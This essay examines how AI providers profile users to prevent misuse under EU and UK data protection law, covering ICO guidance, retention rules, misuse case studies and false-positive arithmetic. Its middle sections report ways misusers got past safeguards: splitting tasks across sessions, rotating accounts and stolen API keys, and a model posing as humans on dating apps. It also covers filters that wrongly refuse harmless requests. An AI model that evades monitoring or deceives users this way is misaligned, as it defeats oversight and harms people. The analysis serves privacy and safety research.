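# Persistent user risk profiling for misuse prevention under data protection law

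## User risk profiling and the law that governs it

User risk profiling is the automated use of personal data to estimate how likely the user of an online service is to misuse it. For a provider of AI services, misuse means using the service to cause or prepare serious harm, or in a way that breaks the provider's usage rules. Examples include writing malware with a coding assistant and drafting fraudulent letters with a chatbot. Providers look for misuse, keep some record of what they find, and take enforcement action against some users, ranging from a warning to a ban or a police report.

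In Europe, the main legal limits on this practice come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the UK's version of it. Both use the same broad definition of profiling in Article 4(4), which covers any automated processing that uses personal data to assess something about an individual. The article's examples include analysing or predicting a person's reliability, behaviour, health, interests or movements. *CHAPTER I*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), reproduces the wording. A staff member who reads a conversation and forms a view of its author is not profiling, because nothing is automated. A program that counts the malware requests the whole service received last week is not profiling either, because it doesn't evaluate any individual.

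### From a flagged request to a suspension

In *Profiling tools for online safety* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes in some detail how these systems work. The ICO wrote this guidance mainly for services on which users see each other's posts, but its *About this guidance* extends it to any organisation that profiles people for "trust and safety", the industry's name for protecting users from harmful experiences. The ICO is now reviewing the guidance because Parliament changed the underlying law in 2025.

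The running example is a fictional provider whose chat assistant has 10 million accounts. People use 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, for serious misuse. Ines is a fictional user of the assistant.

Ines asks the assistant for a program that logs keystrokes without showing an icon. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, flags the request as possible malware. The assistant declines, and the system stores the flag against her account. Eleven days later she asks for an email in the style of a bank's security team. The week after that, she pastes in the names and job titles of a company's finance staff and asks which of them probably approves payments. A filter would probably allow either of the later requests on its own. But a second program reads all three together and raises the account's risk score, a stored estimate of how likely its user is to misuse the service, to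 0.93. The provider's threshold for suspension is 0.9, so the system suspends the account within a minute. Ines may be preparing a fraud, or she may be a security trainer whose client has hired her to send its own staff a fake phishing email, and it is impossible to tell which from the three requests alone.

The ICO's *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* divides such a sequence into four stages: input, analysis, output and application. The inputs are what users write, with details such as the time of writing; what they provide at registration; and what the service observes of their behaviour. For Ines, these are her requests, email address and login pattern. The inputs also include the names of the finance staff, to whom the provider also owes the law's protection even though they have never opened an account.

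Analysis can use machine learning, as the classifier does, or rules that staff write, such as one that selects any account with three flags in thirty days. The output is the score. The ICO considers such outputs likely to be personal data in their own right, because they evaluate an identified user. Ines's score of 0.93 is therefore information about her, even though she did not provide it and has never seen it.

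Application is the stage at which the output affects the user. Here the effect is a suspension; in other cases it might be a warning or the loss of one feature. The ICO also places record-keeping at this stage, including records of decisions to take no action. A score may be the only ground for acting or one of several, and stricter rules apply to solely automated decisions with serious effects.

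Instead of a score, the provider could have kept a violation record, which is a stored list of an account's confirmed breaches. If a reviewer had confirmed that the keystroke request broke the rules, the record would show one breach and contain no prediction about Ines. Many services use such records to run "strike" systems, which ban a user after a fixed number of breaches. A violation record is easier to check than a prediction, but it is still personal data, and the ICO discusses strike systems, among other enforcement measures, alongside profiling tools.

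### Snapshots and running scores

Ines has a running score, which the system updates as she writes. The provider could instead evaluate each user once, such as at login, act on the result and then delete it. The ICO counts both as profiling, the one-time evaluation "even if you delete the information afterwards". This follows from the definition, which depends on whether a system evaluates a person, not on how long anyone keeps the result.

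Deletion still affects how strong the provider's case looks, because the ICO's *How do we demonstrate our compliance with our data protection obligations?* treats long-term, continuous profiling across a whole service as more intrusive than profiling confined to a limited period or one part of the service. But the less intrusive design can miss links between requests. In the example, only account-level monitoring, which analyses many requests from one account together, could have connected what Ines asked for on three separate days.

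A filter that judges the text of one request, blocks the answer and records nothing on the user's account is harder to classify. It evaluates the text more than the person, and the ICO covers content moderation in separate guidance, so the filter probably falls outside the definition of profiling, at least until its results start to count against the user. It still processes personal data whenever the text relates to an identifiable person.

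### Who answers for the data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An online identifier, such as an account number, is enough to identify someone, so the provider can hold personal data about Ines without knowing her name.

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The hypothetical provider is clearly the controller for its own chat assistant, because it built the profiling tool and decided what it would be used for.

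It is less clear who the controller is when another business builds on the provider's model. Suppose a company sells a letter-writing app that sends each customer's request to the provider's model and returns the reply. The company decides what the app is for, so it is a controller for the letter-writing, and the provider may be only its processor. But the provider also scans the traffic for misuse, and that processing needs a controller too.

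AI developers' contracts differ on whether the developer acts as a processor or a controller when it monitors for misuse. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the business customer is the controller and Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, is its processor, although Anthropic may keep data after the contract ends where it needs them "to combat harmful use of the Services". OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among OpenAI's tasks as the customer's processor. Its replacement, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, keeps the processor role but drops the phrase. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) makes the French developer a processor in general but a controller for automated moderation. That moderation includes abuse monitoring of traffic from other firms' software,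 unless the customer has switched on a setting that stops Mistral from retaining data.

In the UK, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* bases each firm's role on who has real influence over the purposes and means of each processing activity, whatever the contract says, so none of these labels is decisive. In one scenario close to misuse monitoring, a consultancy analyses the sentiment of the queries that people type into another firm's application. The consultancy is a processor while it follows the firm's instructions. If the instructions are loose and it relies heavily on its own judgement, it could become a joint controller, which means that the two firms decide on purposes and means together and agree who carries out which duties.

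The ICO goes further for "closed-access" models, where the developer keeps the model's inner workings to itself. It considers joint controllership likely for these models because the developer has already decided the training data, architecture and risk mitigations before any customer is involved. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly disagreed, arguing that a developer has too little influence once a customer deploys the model, and that the developer is a processor or the customer is a separate controller with its own purposes. The consultation drew only 16 responses, according to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, and the ICO kept its position.

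The developers' argument is weaker for misuse monitoring than for ordinary deployment. The ICO lists decisions about profiling tools that only a controller can take: whether to deploy the tool, what it should achieve, which data it uses, what action follows and how long to keep the data. A provider that searches its customers' traffic for breaches of its own usage rules will usually take all of these decisions. Mistral's terms fit that test best, and the invented provider should expect to be a controller for its monitoring even where it is a processor for the replies. The app's users are the most affected. Under the Anthropic and OpenAI addenda, the provider refers a user's request about their data to the business customer, which may not know about any flag.

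### European and British law

The GDPR covers companies established outside the EU if they offer goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU, or monitor behaviour that takes place there. The UK's version applies to foreign companies in the same way, so a Californian provider with users in Lyon and Leeds has to follow both.

The EU and UK versions of the GDPR remain close. The UK retained the GDPR in domestic law, and the ICO's *The UK GDPR* describes the key principles, rights and obligations as unchanged. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then amended the UK version. The European Commission reviewed the amended law and found its safeguards "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (*Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). Personal data can therefore keep flowing from the EU to the UK without further formalities until 27 December 2031, when the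 Commission's decision lapses unless renewed. The two laws are not identical, however, so a design that satisfies one regulator may need changes for the other.

EU law may also change. In October 2026 the member states agreed their position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They also want to add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of identifying details with codes. Three-way negotiations among the EU institutions come next, and the current GDPR applies until they produce a law.

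### The rules in the order a designer meets them

Most of the rules for a profiling system are in Articles 5 to 10 of the GDPR, which the CNPD's *CHAPTER II* reproduces. They would apply to the invented provider's system roughly as follows.

1. Purpose: the provider must collect data for a specific and explicit purpose, such as detecting the preparation of fraud, and may not later put them to an incompatible use.
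2. Legal basis: it needs one of the six grounds in Article 6, and the ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?* points most safety profiling towards either a legal obligation or legitimate interests, a ground that requires a real interest, necessity and a balance against the user's rights.
3. Sensitive data: special category data, which reveal health, beliefs, politics, sexuality and similar matters, need a further exception under Article 9, while Article 10 restricts criminal offence data, which in the ICO's reading can include mere suspicions.
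4. Minimisation: the provider may use no more personal data than its purpose needs.
5. Accuracy: it must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong for that purpose.
6. Storage limits: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.
7. Automated decisions: extra conditions apply when a system takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a user without meaningful human involvement.
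8. Rights of the user: the provider must tell users about the profiling, as the ICO's *How do we use profiling tools fairly and transparently?* stresses, and must deal with their requests to see their data, correct errors or object.
9. Impact assessment: it must set down in writing the risks to people and its measures against them, and must consult the regulator if a high risk remains.

The impact assessment comes last because it draws on all the other answers, but the provider must complete it before the system processes anyone's data. The burden of proof is on the provider throughout, because Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles.

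### Memory against necessity

People who work on safety want such a system to keep a record of each user's past requests, because a careful misuser splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and a user whom the assistant refuses can rephrase the request later. They also want it to predict misuse, because a ban imposed after a fraud comes too late to protect the victims. The ICO accepts part of this case. Its research found that services consider profiling where content analysis alone does not detect the harm.

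However, the profiling must also be necessary, which the ICO reads as more than useful or desirable, though not indispensable. The provider has to consider less intrusive measures, show why they are not enough, and profile in the least intrusive way that works. It also has to weigh how common the harm is and whether users would expect the scrutiny. In the invented provider's case, a thousand accounts in serious misuse could do great damage, but for each of them the system also evaluates 9,999 others, whose owners may have told the assistant about an illness, a divorce or a political cause. Errors can also harm users, and the ICO lists discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of income among the possible harms. If Ines is a trainer, she has just lost a tool she needs for work because of a risk score. This is why the law requires that she be able to contest the decision.

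In a worked example from the ICO, a gaming platform that has relied on users' reports wants software to predict grooming in its forum. It assesses whether reports are enough, concludes that they are not, and adopts the software. It confines the tool to the forum, has people review suspected cases, tells users about the profiling and checks every three months whether the tool works. A chat assistant's provider mostly cannot rely on reports, because nobody else is present in the conversation to make them. The provider's nearest equivalent to reports is to check each request separately and retain nothing about the user. It has to show that this milder measure would miss too much before it can justify keeping a running risk score for each user.

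## Deciding whether misuse can be caught without remembering users

A provider that checks each request separately, and keeps no record of it after the assistant answers, will still catch some misuse. How much it misses depends on whether the signs of misuse appear in a single request, are spread across several requests from one account, or emerge only from comparing different accounts.

"Remembering users" can also mean several things. A provider can store whole conversations, only the flags its filters raised, or a risk score. It can also store conversations but leave them unread until it has a reason to look. An argument for one of these practices does not necessarily justify the others.

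### Misuse that one request reveals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that began in May 2026, when the company's classifier for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and escape the immune system. The classifier needed no record of the user because the application described the work.

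Anthropic's investigators looked further after the block, partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service covert access to American AI models. To hide what its users wrote, the platform used a zero-retention service, under which the AI provider stores no content. The request showed what the user wanted to do, but not why. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines.

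A filter can also read the whole conversation so far, as a chat model does each time it replies. Catching misuse that unfolds within one conversation therefore doesn't require the provider to store anything under the user's account.

### Misuse spread over one account's requests

In the invented example, Ines's requests came on three different days, and only the account connected them. Anthropic reports a similar real case. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, draft price enquiries and write tender documents. The goods, which included magnetometers and oxygen systems for aircrew, had both civilian and military uses, and the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic considers such activity especially hard to identify because each request looks mundane on its own.

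Anthropic says only that it detected breaches of its usage policy and of its rules on which countries it serves, not what revealed them. The user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A filter trained to look for sanctions evasion could have caught such a briefing without the account's history, so the case is weaker evidence that catching misuse requires remembering users than it first appears.

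A more careful group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It concealed what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Anthropic's staff found the group, which had more than one account, through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

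Sometimes the first sign of misuse comes from another company. One Kenyan account produced political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found it after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. The tip meant that Anthropic did not have to spot the pattern unaided, but OpenAI could hardly have recognised repeat offenders without keeping some record of their earlier offences.

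### Misuse spread over many accounts

A person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news. A custom program requested it in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Any one batch might have looked suspicious, but only comparing the accounts could show that one person was behind all 29. Anthropic discovered the operation in an internal investigation, then built detection around the operation's "behavioral signatures" because it expected the person to return with new accounts.

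Reading requests one at a time would have been almost useless against a fraud that Anthropic traced to a Chinese app studio. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude spoke as over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people, who paid to keep chatting and believed the service was fully human. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. According to Anthropic, the deception and the way it made money "were not visible from inside any exchange", although Claude's own reasoning did note the harm in a few sampled conversations.

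The largest case involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is legitimate with permission, but Anthropic's rules forbid it otherwise. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ran a campaign that sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A request for help with a programming task gives little sign of distillation. The volume of requests is a clearer sign, but the provider can see it only after connecting the accounts.

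Connecting accounts takes more data about each user, such as network addresses and payment details, and it can point to the wrong person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The activist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A risk score based on that traffic would have risen for the owners. However, a provider that knows how a customer normally behaves can more easily notice when someone else is using the customer's key.

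### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. These "Mythos-class" models include Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

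The rule overrode the zero-retention agreements that businesses had negotiated and gave those businesses no way to opt out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out. They could keep their old terms only by staying with less capable models.

Under the old terms, Anthropic had agreed not to store these customers' inputs or outputs "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse", but it kept the results of its safety classifiers in any case. It could therefore presumably already see how often an account triggered a filter. The 30-day rule also let it go back to requests that had triggered no filter at the time.

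Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards, state espionage and extortion with stolen data. The second is that the new models can do more damage if misused, which it thought called for a conservative approach. By August it had added a third reason, the theft of customers' credentials, and it repeated that reason in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. There it also rejected the alternative of analysing each interaction separately and discarding the data at once, which it considers insufficient.

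The most direct evidence for this position comes from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that intruders had used compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Several cases don't establish a rate, but they do mean that the benefit is more than theoretical.

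In the same risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A company that accepts such a risk probably believes its own argument, but the argument could still be wrong, and the GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate necessity.

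By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, but only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. These controls reduce how many people see the data, but the automated systems still analyse just as many users.

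Customers objected mostly to having another company hold their data. More than 100 businesses took part in Anthropic's consultations, and Anthropic reports that they generally understood the security argument. But each additional company that holds their data means new notices to their clients, revised contracts and further audits. Many also wanted their own employees to do any human review, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Willing reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally.

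Another worry was where the data would go. In the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, the user TomAnthony quoted an announcement from Amazon's cloud business that the retained data would leave its "data and security boundary". Under Anthropic's current terms, the data stays with Amazon. Willing also attributes the conflict partly to the GDPR, which is too simple, because the GDPR sets no fixed limit that 30 days would exceed. The test is whether the provider needs to keep the data for that long, and for these users.

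In September 2026 Anthropic partly relaxed the rule. It announced a system that keeps the logs in storage the customer controls, and until that system is ready, it lets eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero retention. The rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November, and specifies a minimum retention period of 30 days.

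The new system still analyses a rolling window of each customer's traffic, so Anthropic has not abandoned its claim that detection needs memory. The interim arrangement is harder to reconcile with that claim, because for some months the company is offering certain customers its most capable generally available model with filters on live traffic but no stored conversations. Presumably it considers established businesses using the model for internal work a lower risk. If so, a provider could vary how much customer data it retains by type of customer.

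### What Microsoft and OpenAI do

Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform and looks for recurring abuse. According to its November 2025 documentation, classifiers first label harmful text or images in requests and answers and give each a severity level. A second stage then scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated attempts to defeat the safeguards raise the score.

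Another AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and the monitoring system does not store what that model processes. Authorised employees review cases where the automated result falls short of the required confidence level. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees are based there. Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse above a threshold, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

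Azure's pattern detection relies heavily on classifier signals, so a provider may be able to recognise recurring abuse from a history of flags without a full archive of conversations. However, Azure's customer is usually a business, and its score may reflect the conduct of thousands of people who use its app. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without this review, but gives no figure.

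OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some misuse is visible only over time. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previewed a system that looks for such patterns while the content stays in customer-controlled storage or encrypted with customer-controlled keys. Until then, its safety checks for zero-retention customers had evaluated each interaction individually.

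For other business customers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with advance written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the requests that its classifiers flag. This is a narrower use of memory than Anthropic's, because OpenAI first needs a reason to look at a particular customer, and even then it keeps only flagged requests. But it no longer has the customer's earlier requests, so a slow and careful attacker who never sets off a filter may never give OpenAI a reason to start keeping them.

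OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer consumers more cautiously when their recent chats show warning signs. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the same plan lets ChatGPT end a chat in which someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. Ending a chat requires only the current conversation, while taking recent chats into account requires memory. The consequence of using that memory is a more cautious answer, which is much milder than a suspension. This is probably still profiling, since an automated system evaluates the user from past conversations. How intrusive it is depends on how far back the system looks and whether it stores its conclusions.

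### The case against memory

Better filters may make remembering users largely unnecessary. In the period covered by its threat report, Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models, which are subject to the 30-day rule, except in one distillation case. For cyberattacks, the company points to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful tasks. If those safeguards explain the result, remembering users may have contributed little. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the period ended, and the 30-day rule had applied from its first day. Nobody can tell from this record whether so little misuse was found because of the filters, the stored logs or the short period.

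A filter can also limit harm without identifying anyone. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to the weakest ones, and Anthropic estimates that those models gave only limited help, mostly clerical. A provider whose purpose is to prevent serious assistance may therefore achieve it even when it fails to notice the user.

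The best figure on the limits of filters comes from an Iranian operation that built phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the user had split the work into smaller tasks in later sessions. This supports the argument for memory, though it comes from one operation and Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller tasks.

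Offenders who open new accounts are a harder problem for those who favour remembering users. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A risk score stored against a closed account does not stop its owner from opening another. The score works best against people who lack the skill or motivation to switch accounts. The most dangerous users, who are the main justification for the score, are probably the least likely to be in that group.

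Bans may still slow an operation down, because opening accounts takes time and money. A provider can also keep a record of the conduct instead of the person, as Anthropic does when it builds detection around an operation's habits. A stored description of how a fake-news program formats its requests need not contain anyone's personal data. But the provider must still compare that description with every user's traffic, and if it counts a match against an account, it is again evaluating a person.

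None of the three companies has published how many cases it found only because it remembered earlier requests. Anthropic reports that users filed 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and that 1,700 succeeded, but its figures don't show which method led to the bans. It also reports that a search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for harm. The search shows what a company can find with stored logs, but not what filters would have found in the same traffic.

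Besides revealing patterns, stored conversations let a company check for misuse after a safeguard fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting switched off both the filters for biological risks and the record of flags for contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the stored transcripts and found no concerning misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. But the gap lasted eleven months, so a 30-day archive would have covered only a small part of it, and the same reasoning could be used to defend much longer storage.

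A provider could measure the missing figure by running its best single-request filter and its account-level monitoring on the same month of traffic, having reviewers confirm the results, and counting the cases that only the monitoring found. Suppose the invented provider's filter finds 600 of the 1,000 misused accounts, while account-level monitoring finds those 600 and another 200. The benefit of remembering users is then the additional 200 accounts, not all 800. To find them, the provider would monitor 10 million accounts, or 50,000 for each additional case. That could still be worthwhile if the 200 included the most dangerous users.

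This test requires stored traffic. A provider that keeps none could run a short trial on a sample of accounts and delete the data afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold 30 days of logs for many customers, so they could run the test now.

### Questions for a necessity test

Before the invented provider decides to remember its users, it should be able to answer the following questions with evidence from its own service.

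1. Which harm is the memory meant to prevent, and do its signs appear in one request, across one account or only across several? Evidence about fraud networks doesn't justify keeping a history for a harm that a filter can recognise at once.
2. How much of that harm does the best available filter miss when it can read the whole current conversation, and how serious are the missed cases?
3. How many of the missed cases would memory catch in practice, given that some offenders will change accounts or use stolen ones?
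4. Would a smaller memory catch nearly as many? The provider could store flags instead of conversations, begin only after a first flag, or limit the memory to its most capable models.
5. Does the purpose require the provider to identify the user, or would a more cautious answer or a blocked request be enough?
6. What result would lead the provider to stop, and when will it next check?

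## Setting a threshold when serious misuse is rare

A provider that keeps risk profiles of its users must set a threshold, the score or number of flags at which it takes enforcement action. Serious misuse is so rare that even a fairly accurate filter flags mostly harmless people. This affects where the provider should set the threshold and what it can truthfully record about users above it.

### One flag or two

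Suppose that over three months a filter flags 90% of the invented provider's 1,000 misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000. That makes 900 correct flags and 99,990 wrong ones. The filter's precision, the share of flagged users who are misusing the service, is 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9%. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 111 harmless users for each misuser.

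A 1% error rate means that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless users, not that 99% of its flags are right. Harmless users outnumber misusers by almost 10,000 to one, so the filter would wrongly flag almost 100 harmless users for every misuser. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 11,000.

The provider could instead wait for a second flag. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong flag does not make another more likely, the second flag picks out 810 of the 900 misusers and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless users. Precision rises to 45%, but the provider misses another 90 misusers.

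Errors are rarely independent, though. A nurse who asks about lethal doses of painkillers will probably ask something similar next month, and a security researcher may ask about malware every day. If the filter flags one in ten of the wrongly flagged users a second time, 9,999 harmless users remain flagged and precision is only 7.5%.

| Rule | Misusers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
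|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| Two flags, one error in ten repeats | 810 | 9,999 | 7.5% |
| Three flags, independent errors | 729 | about 10 | 99% |
| Three flags, one error in ten repeats each time | 729 | about 1,000 | 42% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. The harmless users who have been flagged twice are those whose ordinary requests look most like misuse, so more than one in ten of them may be flagged a third time.

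### The same calculation in odds

Odds make it easier to see how much each flag adds. Before any flag, the odds that an account's user is a misuser are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of misusers it hits divided by the share of harmless users it hits:

odds after the flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The first flag has a likelihood ratio of 90% ÷ 1%, or 90, which raises the odds of misuse to 90 to 9,999. A second, independent flag multiplies them by 90 again, to 8,100 to 9,999, or a 45% chance of misuse. If one in ten false flags repeats, the second flag's ratio is 90% ÷ 10%, or 9, and the odds are then 810 to 9,999, or a 7.5% chance.

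The provider can also work backwards from a target precision. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence against an account needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 90,000. Repeated flags from one filter may never reach that ratio, but a different kind of detector might add more evidence. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) combined a classifier that reads the text with a "probe" that reads the model's internal activity, and the two appeared to capture complementary signals. However, their evidence came from attempts to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't establish that the two detectors make independent mistakes about nurses.

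The same reasoning applies to a numerical score. The fictional user Ines had a risk score of 0.93. If the provider trained its scoring model on equal numbers of misused and ordinary accounts and never corrected for that, her score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. At the real rate of one misuser in 10,000, her chance of being a misuser would be about 0.13%, rather than 93%.

Some scores measure severity rather than likelihood. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that rates the severity of a text from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose moderation. A novelist's violent scene could receive a high score without its author being any more likely to hurt someone.

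### A score that fades

A simple count of flags grows with the age of an account. Suppose the invented provider's filter assesses every account once every 90 days, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless user each time. If flags never expire, about 5,900 harmless users will have at least two flags after four assessments (roughly a year), and about 169,000 will after 20 assessments (about five years).

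A fading score avoids this accumulation. Each flag adds 1 to the score, and its weight then halves every 90 days:

score = sum over all flags of 0.5^(days since the flag ÷ 90)

A flag is worth 1 on the first day, 0.5 after 90 days and 0.25 after 180. With a threshold of 1.5, two flags reach it only if the second comes within 90 days of the first, while the first is still worth at least 0.5. In the example above, about 1,000 harmless users would be over the threshold at any one assessment, regardless of how old their accounts were.

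The rule is slightly stricter than "two flags in 90 days" suggests. Three flags also reach 1.5 if each comes 130 days after the last, because the older two still contribute 0.37 and 0.14. A researcher whom the filter flags every four months would therefore cross the threshold on the third flag. If the provider wants to count only pairs of flags within 90 days of each other, it should write that into the rule instead of relying on the formula.

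Fading also helps a misuser who waits between attempts. The right half-life depends on how quickly the misuse in question usually develops, and 90 days is only an example. Fading does not delete flags. With a 90-day half-life, a flag still carries 6% of its original weight after a year, so the provider needs a separate date for erasing it.

### Published error rates

The invented error rates are close to those of a real tool. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a formula that scores whole conversations for signs of an attack on a model's safeguards. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the other conversations, mostly role-play, creative writing and discussion of what AI can do. Its precision was as high as 81.5% because attacks were common in the test set, making up 588 of the 10,654 conversations, or about one in 18. The paper describes the tool as specific enough for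 production use. On a service where one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.75%.

Anthropic has reported much lower rates for filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported a system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so the rate of wrong flags is even lower.

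But 0.05% is a rate per exchange (one request and its answer), while a provider suspends accounts. If every exchange had that chance of being flagged, a user with 20 exchanges would have a 1% chance of at least one flag, and a user with 200 would have almost a 10% chance. In practice, the flags probably fall on fewer users, who receive several each. Fewer users are then flagged at all, but a second flag is less informative.

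Error rates are far higher on harmless conversations that resemble misuse. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a detector that assessed whole conversations flagged 120 of 587 such cases (20.4%) by mistake. A cruder method in the same study, which looked for risky words, caught just 18.1% of unsafe conversations once its threshold was high enough to limit false flags to 4.9% of harmless ones. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of less than 4, which is nearly useless against odds of 1 to 9,999.

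Developers often accept more false alarms to miss less misuse. OpenAI favoured recall, the share of dangerous cases that a filter catches, for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. On a difficult test set, its monitor for biological risks caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. Its precision, the share of flagged content that was dangerous, was 64.7%, but that figure would not carry over to ordinary traffic, where dangerous content is much rarer. Anthropic likewise chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026 and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests.

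A comparison that OpenAI published in September 2026 illustrates this trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how two OpenAI models and their safeguards handled biology questions. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The likelihood ratio of a refusal therefore fell from about 66 to 18, so a refusal by the stricter model is weaker evidence against the person who asked. The harmless requests in this test are deliberately close to the boundary, and there are only 144 of them according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, so the rise amounts to about five requests.

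A provider comparing filters should be wary of a single summary figure such as the commonly used F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models on finding disloyal employees in an invented company. Two models had the same F1 of 0.80, but one wrongly escalated 2.1% of the innocent staff and the other 81.3%.

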